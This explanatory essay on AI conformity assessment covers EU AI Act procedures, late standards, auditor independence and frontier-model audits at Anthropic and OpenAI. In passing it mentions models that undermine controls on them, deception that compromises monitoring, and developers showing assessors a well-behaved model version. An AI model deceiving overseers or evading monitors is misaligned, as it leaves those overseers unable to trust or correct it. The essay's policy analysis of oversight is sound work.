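If the company also sells its software to the police, the market surveillance authority, often a data protection authority, replaces the notified body in the Annex VII procedure. But if the company has applied all the standards, it can choose internal control for the police version too. In an urgent case, the police may start using a system before anyone has assessed it, as long as they request authorisation without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system and discard the results.

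**CV screening.** The vendor of the tool for ranking job applicants must use internal control, whether or not standards exist. Without standards, the stadium software would need an outside assessment, but the CV vendor would only have more freedom. It could keep its own limits of 85 per cent agreement with recruiters and a 90 per cent shortlisting ratio for women, judge whether they satisfy the Act, and sign the declaration. The vendor can pay a private certifier for a second opinion, but that certificate would not replace its own assessment or create a presumption of conformity.

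A similar product might avoid the high-risk class. The Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a common format. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so a ranking tool could not use it. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, and must document their reasons. In 2025 the Commission proposed to stop requiring providers to register exempted systems publicly. The law firm Cooley reports that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, rejected this and only simplified the registration. So outsiders can still see which companies have claimed the exemption.

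EU medical device law generally requires a notified body to assess diagnostic software, such as a program that marks possible tumours on lung scans. This requirement also makes the software's AI high-risk under the AI Act. One notified body can assess the software against both sets of requirements in a single procedure.

The Omnibus closed a gap in that procedure. As first adopted, the AI Act required the notified body to examine an AI product's technical documentation but not always the maker's quality management system. Jacobs and colleagues warned that the Commission's draft amendment would create the opposite gap by allowing some bodies to assess the management system without testing the AI. The adopted amendment requires an assessment of the quality management system and keeps the notified body's powers to examine documentation, demand tests and inspect the model.

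Another gap concerns custom-made medical devices. Jacobs and colleagues explain that most of these need no outside assessment, even in risk classes that normally require one. AI that serves as a safety component in such a device is therefore not high-risk under the AI Act. This could include diagnostic software made to order for a patient, even if an error might kill the patient. The manufacturer would avoid both assessment by a notified body and the AI Act's requirements on data, accuracy and oversight.

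### The late standards

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects: risk management, datasets, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, is drafting them. By late October 2026, only the quality management standard was finished, according to European Parliament Research. Stadium operators, employers and hospitals therefore still have no harmonised standard for judging how well a high-risk system works.

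The timetable was unrealistic from the start. The Commission made its request in May 2023, almost 14 months before the EU published the Act, so the drafters began work on requirements that legislators were still changing. The first deadline, in April 2025, came less than ten months after publication. In June 2025 the Commission extended it by only four months, to August. By comparison, CEN has been revising its standard for pressure cookers, a well-understood product, since at least 2019.

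The drafters could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 either, because it does not fully align with the Act. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged in a letter that protecting fundamental rights through product safety law might seem a new challenge for standards writers.

The procedures of European standards bodies add further delay. Experts, whose employers usually pay for their time, seek consensus on a draft. National standards bodies from 34 countries then comment and vote. The Commission must then accept the standard and cite it in the Official Journal. The faster procedure that CEN and CENELEC adopted in 2025 removes a vote but cannot settle disagreements about what the text should require.

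### Should private bodies define how to protect rights?

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and critics doubt that they should decide what protecting fundamental rights requires. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, reported in January 2025 that 55 per cent of JTC 21's 143 members came from companies or consultancies. It later complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, that the Commission had not ensured a balanced mix of interests (CADE, *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process*). The standards bodies do not have to publish the names of the people involved or the minutes of their meetings.

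The Commission had already defended the process in its January 2025 letter. It said that its request to the standards bodies stressed inclusiveness and expertise in fundamental rights, and that it was unusually closely involved in the work itself. It added that consumer, trade union, children's rights and equality organisations were taking part in greater numbers than for other product safety laws. There is also a practical argument for the arrangement, because few legislators know how to test a face-recognition system, and engineers can revise a standard more easily than Parliament can amend a law.

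Consumer and trade union organisations can take part, but they can only give opinions on European standards, while national standards bodies vote on them. They also have far fewer people to send to meetings than a large technology company.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with a reply from the European Commission (2026). Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Anjinho had nevertheless asked the Commission for improvements. She thought the public should be able to see more of the drafting.

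In March 2024, Euronews (2024) reported that the European Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, despite their copyright. Two non-profit organisations had requested the standards from the Commission, which refused. The ruling makes it easier for people to read the finished standards that affect them, but it does not give them a say in how they are written.

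Much of the dispute is about which decisions are technical. JTC 21 is well placed to specify how the CV vendor should compare shortlisting rates for women and men, and how many applications it needs for a reliable result. But how large a difference to allow is a question about discrimination. If a standard allowed a ratio between the two rates as low as 80 per cent, a vendor at 82 per cent would gain a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, although a rejected applicant could still sue under discrimination law. If the standard set no limit, the vendor would choose one. Elected legislators would have a better claim to set the limit than JTC 21 or the vendor, but the Act leaves it open.

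### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

The lack of standards eventually led to a change in the law. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and face identification | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
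| AI in products that EU safety law covers, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union says in the Omnibus that it delayed the rules mainly because standards, common specifications and other guidance were late, and because member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act requires. Applying the rules on time would have raised companies' costs by more than the legislators thought justified.

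The Commission had proposed that the rules take effect some months after it confirmed that standards were available, and no later than the dates in the table. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. Companies now know when the rules will start, but not whether the standards will be ready by then. If the last standards appear in mid-2027, the provider of a hiring tool will have about six months to apply them.

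The delay also exempts more systems for longer. The high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the new date. According to the Omnibus, a provider that lawfully sold one unit before that date can keep selling others of the same type and model. A company could therefore launch a face-identification system in November 2027 and sell it for years without the required assessment, as long as it did not change the design significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The CV vendor would probably benefit only briefly, because it replaces the underlying model every month.

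Machinery leaves the Act's main regime, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements for AI in machines to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the Commission must request standards that satisfy both the AI Act and the relevant product law. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), companies could then follow one set of standards instead of two.

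Some who wanted lighter rules were still dissatisfied. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time. This is largely right about assessment procedures, because the CV vendor will face the same self-assessment in 2027 as it would have in 2026, and the stadium company will still need a notified body unless the standards become available.

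### Designating the notified bodies

Before a firm can become a notified body, a national authority must verify its independence and expertise. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification* explains that the authority then officially informs the Commission and the other member states, and that only bodies notified in this way may carry out the assessments the Act reserves for them.

The Omnibus makes designation simpler in several ways:

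- Where a product law provides for it, a body can submit one application and go through one assessment for both that law and the AI Act.
- A body designated under several product laws needs to apply only once under the AI Act.
- Authorities can reuse documents and certificates from a body's earlier designations.
- A new list of codes defines what each body may assess. To assess the stadium software, a body would need the code for remote biometric identification and probably the one for systems that process images and video. Agents fall under a code for emerging technologies.

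The codes should stop a body that understands lifts from certifying a tumour detector. They could also leave some combinations of product and technology with very few assessors. (For some systems, the Omnibus makes the Commission itself responsible for assessment before sale.)

For now, bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can also assess the AI inside them, if an authority has checked their independence and competence under the product law. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The European Union's explanatory text describes this interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the rules for AI in products take effect. The operative article sets only the deadline for applying, so it is unclear whether a body could keep assessing AI while waiting for a decision.

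It is also unclear how many bodies member states have designated under the Act. The Commission lists designations in NANDO, its public register of notified bodies, but neither Cooley's nor Orrick's summary of the Omnibus gives a figure. Indirect evidence suggests slow progress. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are behind in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies. A Commission document on IPEX, a website where EU parliaments exchange documents, lists guidelines on the designation procedure as still to come.

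A shortage of notified bodies would not affect the CV vendor, which does not need one. The device manufacturer might have to wait for its usual assessor to obtain a second designation. If the standards are also late, the stadium company could not lawfully launch a new system after 2 December 2027 until it found a notified body with the right codes and time to do the work.

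## Who pays the assessor and who checks the assessor

A device manufacturer that needs a notified body picks one and pays its fees. Companies that want an ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 certificate also choose and pay their own auditors. Critics suspect that such assessors go easy on their clients. Their argument has four steps:

1. The assessed company chooses the assessor and pays the fee.
2. The assessor wants the company to come back next year.
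3. Outsiders can rarely tell a lenient assessment from a strict one.
4. Assessors therefore drift towards leniency, because strictness loses them clients and leniency seldom costs them their reputation.

### When leniency pays

Suppose an assessor makes $200,000 a year in profit from a client, and a failing verdict would drive the client away for five years. Failing the client would then cost the assessor $1 million. If anyone exposes a false pass, the assessor loses other business worth $10 million. A purely selfish assessor will be lenient whenever the chance of exposure is below 10 per cent.

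An assessor with many clients depends less on keeping any one of them happy, and has more to lose if it is caught favouring a client. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that other industries often treat a client as a threat to a firm's independence once it brings in 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's annual fees. Few companies build the most capable AI models, so assessors of these models may find it hard to stay below such a limit.

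Some of the best-known AI assessors do not take fees from the companies they assess. METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no payment for its study of how much AI is speeding up research at the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But these assessors still need the company's permission to see its models and records, and Brundage and colleagues point out that an assessor may avoid unwelcome findings to keep that access. The need for repeat access can therefore put the same pressure on an assessor funded by donations as the need for repeat fees puts on a paid one.

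Outsiders can detect leniency more easily under some criteria than others. A second laboratory can repeat the test of whether a pressure cooker's lid unlocks above 4 kilopascals. But if an assessor concludes that the risk from a model is low, a second assessor may disagree even if neither was lenient. An assessor can also help a client without saying anything false, by agreeing to leave the riskiest matters out of the assessment.

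The argument gives good reason to expect pressure towards leniency, but we can't tell from it how strong that pressure is. The best evidence on its strength comes from Indian factories.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since the 1990s the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid a private auditor certified by the state pollution regulator. The auditor measured pollution in the factory's chimneys and waste water and reported the readings to the regulator, which could fine or close the factory.

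Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories. They left about half under the old rules. For the other half, which they chose at random, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so the factory's opinion of an auditor no longer affected the auditor's income.
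- Separate technical teams went back to a random sample of factories soon after the auditor's visit and measured the same pollutants again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

The researchers also took repeat measurements at factories under the old rules. Auditors there reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney gas, but the true figure was 59 per cent. The false readings tended to be just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing convenient numbers and not merely measuring badly.

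Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not. The same auditors reported more accurately under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement did not depend on getting rid of dishonest auditors. In response, factories cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between factories, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts.

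This is strong evidence that how an assessor is chosen and paid can corrupt assessments, and that a regulator can repair much of the damage. But the researchers made the changes at nearly the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from random assignment, pooled pay or repeat checks. A government that adopted only one of them might see a much smaller improvement.

Some parts of the Gujarat audit scheme carry over to AI better than others. A laboratory can re-measure the share of women whom a CV-screening tool shortlists, much as Gujarat's technical teams re-measured soot, if the vendor has kept the same version. Repeat checks would work less well on a judgement that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer. Gujarat also had many auditors who could do the same job. Its regulator could close a factory, whereas an honest report about an AI model has less effect if nobody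 has the power to act on it.

### Privacy seals

In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, an American organisation that certified privacy practices for a fee. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared certified sites with others, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. He reported that 5.4 per cent of TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, against 2.5 per cent of the other sites tested, so visitors who chose sites by the seal would have been more likely to reach an untrustworthy one.

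Edelman argued that sites with bad reputations are keener to apply for a seal because they gain more from it than sites people already trust. A strict certifier would turn them away, but TRUSTe checked too little to do so. The results for BBBOnLine, a competitor that was harder to satisfy, support this explanation, since its certified sites were slightly more trustworthy than average. Both organisations charged the sites they certified, so being paid by the client does not by itself make a certifier's seal worthless.

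One weakness of the study is that TRUSTe certified how sites handled personal data, while SiteAdvisor mostly tested for other faults. A site could meet the terms of its seal and still send spam. More direct evidence about TRUSTe came in 2014, when the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, charged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. TRUSTe settled for $200,000.

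The lesson applies most directly to voluntary AI certificates, because vendors of weak products have the most reason to buy a certificate that is easy to get. Compulsory assessment removes this problem by requiring every vendor to apply, but it doesn't make the assessor stricter.

### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland certified

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants that it had secretly filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of approved medical silicone. Hundreds of thousands of women received them. EU law required PIP to use a notified body, and from 1997 this was TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. PIP staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had noticed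 that the implants ruptured unusually often.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have shown that the company was not buying enough approved silicone. In February 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left liability to national law, and Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim that June. In a different case in 2020, the same German court accepted that patients could in principle sue a notified body that had neglected its duties.

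French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed that decision in 2015, and France's highest civil court overturned the reversal in 2018. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent. TÜV Rheinland maintained throughout that PIP had deceived it as well.

The PIP case is weak evidence that clients corrupt their assessors, though people often cite it as proof. The failure can be explained without assuming that TÜV Rheinland wanted to please PIP. TÜV Rheinland followed a procedure that let the manufacturer decide what the inspectors saw, and the law did not require more. An assessor paid by the state could have followed the same procedure and failed in the same way.

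That makes the case more relevant to AI. A developer could show an assessor a well-behaved version of a model and sell another, or leave an embarrassing dataset out of the file. The EU's medical device rules now require surprise audits of manufacturers. The AI Act's procedure for notified bodies requires periodic audits but no surprise ones. If courts read the Act as they read the old medical device law, an AI assessor that reviews only the file may have met its legal obligations.

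### The White House accord

In the United States, the main commitment to outside assessment of the most capable models is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six groups of companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (text available from the American Presidency Project). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers that developers should have: internal controls that monitor their models' abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees all three. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal requirements.

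The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December the White House announced some, after a meeting with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls |
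| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract. Stan observes that the auditor has no deadline for finishing the work. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* describes the job loosely, as "to monitor model safety".

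The accord does not say who qualifies as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is judging, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and independent checks on the assessors' work.

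Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and so would profit from such rules. Another commentary, Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), which is linked to the assurance firm A-LIGN, openly says that a credible audit market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Both firms could gain from more demand for audits and from entry rules that small research groups would struggle to meet. Their criticism of the accord is still correct. But the details of any qualification rule deserve scrutiny, because they could favour experience in auditing companies' paperwork over skill in testing models.

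### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the signatories have already let outside assessors into their offices. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that staff from METR were receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic also works, on narrower terms, with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture.

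A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research is studying whether OpenAI's models try to undermine the controls on them. METR is looking for misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor training. OpenAI's own researchers will be the main readers of Goodfire's work.

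The terms differ in ways that matter to anyone who reads the results:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, with ongoing access | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, for six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
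| Redactions | Anthropic can require them for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the company can block | No veto over reports | What employees said, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | All results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

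Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. This is an improvement, since Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review of its risk report. Anthropic can still require redactions, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes. OpenAI can ask its assessors both to redact and to delay publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared for their trade secrets.

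Redaction can have much of the effect of a veto. A committee of the British House of Commons asked about Anthropic's heavy redactions in METR's study of AI-driven research. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to provide the full version. White said that the missing information could help other developers move faster, and accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The conflict between confidentiality and verification is real, since a description of how to speed up AI research is valuable to competitors.

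OpenAI's terms handle this problem slightly better in one respect. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the evidence will reach people with authority over the company, though not people outside it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats a similar right to explain the limits of an assessment as essential.

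In other respects, OpenAI's assessors clearly have less freedom. They cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious gap because a company's newest and most capable models are often unreleased. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot as a voluntary step with credible partners but concludes that it does not fulfil that pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from AI safety researchers.

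A dispute broke out within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Outside researchers warned that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding (EconoTimes, 2026, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*). Whoever is right about the agreement, Apollo's public complaint suggests that assessors without legal powers do not always stay quiet to keep their access, though Apollo could not make OpenAI show it more.

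*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is a weak check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. The post also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify some people with such ties. METR has still published sharp criticism of Anthropic's risk report, which is some evidence of independence, though nobody knows what an assessor without those ties would have written.

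### Four levels of assurance

Readers of these reports need to know how far to trust them. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state one of four "AI Assurance Levels" in every audit of a leading AI developer. The level describes how much the auditor checked and how much the auditor took on trust. It is not a grade for the company, because an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

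| Level | Typical work | What it can find | What it would probably miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks or a few months of testing one system from outside, with a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the documents | Anything the company conceals; differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months of work with partial access to the internals of important systems, decision records and staff | Sloppy practice; test results that the company has cherry-picked | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
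| 3, high | Years of work with full access to all models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that has compromised the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks by several independent teams, with tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

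The paper acknowledges that the cost figures are loose guesses. It recommends level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 it described level 3 as very difficult and level 4 as infeasible, but said that level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if investment began soon.

The scheme is useful because it requires auditors to state whether they assumed the company is honest, as they do at levels 1 and 2. TÜV Rheinland's announced visits to PIP relied on the same assumption, and a level-2 audit could miss a comparable fraud at an AI company. METR's study at Anthropic, which took eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data, looks closest to level 2. Transluce's six-week assessment at OpenAI falls between levels 1 and 2. Neither comes near level 3, where auditors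 may examine any part of the company and someone other than the company must pay them.

The paper also has interested parties among its many authors, including staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, all of which would get more work if developers adopted its proposals. A stated level can mislead as easily as a certificate if readers assume that "level 2" means fairly safe.

### Remedies and what they cost

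Accreditation is the most familiar remedy, but the Gujarat auditors had the regulator's certification, and TÜV Rheinland was a designated notified body. Accreditation checks whether an assessor can do good work, but not whether it has. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an "auditor of auditors" that inspects finished audits, modelled on the board the United States set up to oversee company auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed. Several US bills would have the government license assessors of AI developers.

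Accreditation reduces the supply of assessors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety assessments of frontier AI. Many experts own shares in the companies they would have to judge. A rule that excluded all of them, or made people wait for years after leaving a developer, could leave almost no qualified assessors. As a compromise, the paper suggests letting people with recent ties work on a narrow technical part of an audit but not lead it.

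If a regulator assigned the assessor, companies could no longer shop around for a lenient one. This worked in Gujarat because one competent auditor could replace another. AI assessors specialise, and a team that is good at assessing biological risks may know little about deception. If only one group can do the job, the regulator has no real choice. A newly assigned team also needs time to learn how the company works, and the company has to share its secrets with people it doesn't know. Notified bodies under the AI Act would be easier to assign than frontier assessors once there are several with the same codes.

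Pooled fees break the link between an assessor's verdict and its income. If the six companies that agreed to the White House deadlines each paid for one level-2 audit through a common fund, the fund would need at least $6 million. They could afford that, but somebody has to set the fees, and a fee that is too low leads to a hasty audit. An assessor on a fixed fee also has no financial reason to do more than the minimum, which is why the Gujarat researchers added repeat checks and bonuses for accuracy. Insurers could pay instead, since they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But an insurer cares only about losses it has to cover, so it would have little reason to pay for studying a catastrophe whose losses would far exceed its coverage. Brundage and colleagues find the evidence too limited to recommend any one payment model.

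Repeat checks can make leniency unprofitable. Suppose a regulator repeats one assessment in five, chosen at random, and the second team catches a false pass 80 per cent of the time. The lenient assessor in the earlier example then faces a 16 per cent chance of exposure each time, above the 10 per cent at which leniency stops paying. After five lenient assessments, the chance of exposure is 58 per cent.

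The second team's work adds perhaps a fifth to the cost of assessment, and that team needs the same access as the first. For frontier AI, the access is harder to secure than the money. Anthropic, for example, would not show an unredacted report even to Parliament.

Making assessors liable for negligence gives them a reason to be careful even when nobody repeats their work. It also gives victims someone to sue when the maker has gone bankrupt, as PIP had. But litigation can be slow. The Paris ruling on PIP came eleven years after the fraud came to light. Liability also does little to deter assessors too small to pay damages, which may include METR, with its few dozen staff. Assessors that could pay would charge more to cover their insurance, or refuse the riskiest clients, which society most needs them to examine. Brundage and colleagues propose to protect auditors from some legal risks if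 they follow established good practice, but auditors might then do only what the protection requires.

A company can defeat all of these remedies if it controls what the assessor sees. Apollo would still have had its problem at OpenAI if a regulator had chosen it, a common fund had paid it and a second team had checked its work. A notified body can refuse the certificate when a provider withholds evidence, but voluntary assessors have no such sanction. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors do as financial auditors do and count a refusal of access against the company if it has no good reason. This will sometimes be unfair to a company with a secret worth protecting, so they would let an arbitrator decide whether the reason was good enough.

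## One public agency or many licensed assessors

An arbitrator could decide whether a developer may withhold a document, but someone with more authority has to decide whether the developer may release the model. Legislators have four separate choices to make, so few actual schemes fit either of the two options that people who propose AI laws often describe: a centralised system, in which one public agency examines everything, or a distributed one, with a market of private assessors licensed by the government.

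### The four choices

1. Who sets the criterion that a system or developer has to meet?
2. Who does the testing?
3. Who decides whether the system may go on sale?
4. What does a favourable result do in law?

The EU uses both public and private bodies to regulate pressure cookers. Legislators and a standards body set one criterion for the whole EU, while many private notified bodies test the designs and can withhold the certificate each one needs before sale.

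The choice of who tests a model is largely independent of the choice of who can block it. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models but cannot stop their release. One American bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that no government employee had tested.

A certificate's legal effect determines why a developer would want it. If it is a condition of sale, the developer cannot sell the product without it. If it creates a presumption of conformity, an authority that doubts the product has to show that it does not conform. If it reduces liability, its value is limited to the lawsuits it would help the developer defeat.

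### Designs from 2016 to 2025

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the American lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed that Congress create an agency to define AI, write rules for testing it and certify systems as safe. Developers would run the tests and the agency's staff would review the results. Certification would be voluntary, and the agency would have no power to ban anything. If a certified system hurt someone, the victim would have to prove negligence. The companies behind an uncertified system would be strictly liable, so its victims would not have to prove fault.

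Suppose a developer expects its system to cause $10 million of harm. Without a certificate, it pays the full amount. With a certificate, it pays $2.5 million if victims can prove negligence in only a quarter of cases, so it will apply as long as certification, including the delay, costs less than $7.5 million. This incentive works only for harms that the developer can pay for. A company with $1 billion in assets loses the same $1 billion whether its system does $1 billion of damage or $100 billion, so liability gives it no reason to prevent damage beyond the first $1 billion.

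In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt, another American lawyer, proposed an agency that would sort algorithms into classes, partly by how hard they are to predict and explain. It would set standards for some, require disclosure for others, and keep the most dangerous off the market until it had approved them. Tutt argued that courts act after the harm and struggle to trace an injury to a particular decision in an algorithm's design. Some harms are also spread so thinly that no victim has enough reason to sue.

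The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in 2019 and developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators. Every developer must hire one but can choose which. The private regulators compete to find cheap and effective methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the target.

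The proposal works best where the government can observe the outcome. If a fleet of cars covers 300 million miles without a death, the 3/*n* rule gives 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is at most one per 100 million miles, slightly below the rate for American drivers. The risk of catastrophe from frontier models is much harder to estimate this way. If ten models each spend a year on sale without a catastrophe, the risk could still be as high as 26 per cent per model per year at the same confidence level. A careless private regulator could therefore keep a clean record for a long time. The government would have to judge the regulator's methods instead, which requires the expertise that the market was supposed to provide.

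California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, combined private regulators with Scherer's reward. In an early version, the state's attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models, after each organisation had presented a plan for keeping the models' risks acceptable. If a model injured someone while certified, its developer could have used the certification as a defence in court. The bill stalled in the state Senate that year. A Texas law offers a related reward without licensed assessors. It gives a company a defence against state enforcement if the company finds a violation through its own testing or substantially follows a recognised risk-management framework.

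### FRONTIER: licensed verifiers and emergency orders

OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, but *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a later shift towards requiring developers to publish safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's account of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The 2026 bills add outsiders to check the framework.

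The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and groups their developers by revenue and spending over the previous three years. Its lead sponsors were Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill reached the House on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Tier | Threshold | Main duties added at this tier |
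|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a covered model | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain a government-licensed verifier |

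The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte defended the spending thresholds as a way to spare smaller innovators red tape. Under the same thresholds, a small company that trained a dangerous model cheaply would have no outside assessor.

The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework. Suppose the framework promises one afternoon of tests to see whether a model will help with biological weapons. If the records show that the developer ran the tests, it has complied, but the verifier still has to judge whether one afternoon is enough.

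The verifier must decide whether the developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident, of certain kinds, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth $20 billion. A verifier who puts the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster at 1 per cent would calculate an expected loss of $10 billion and pass the developer, while one who puts it at 3 per cent would calculate $30 billion and fail it. No current test can show which estimate is more accurate, so the choice of verifier could determine whether the developer passes.

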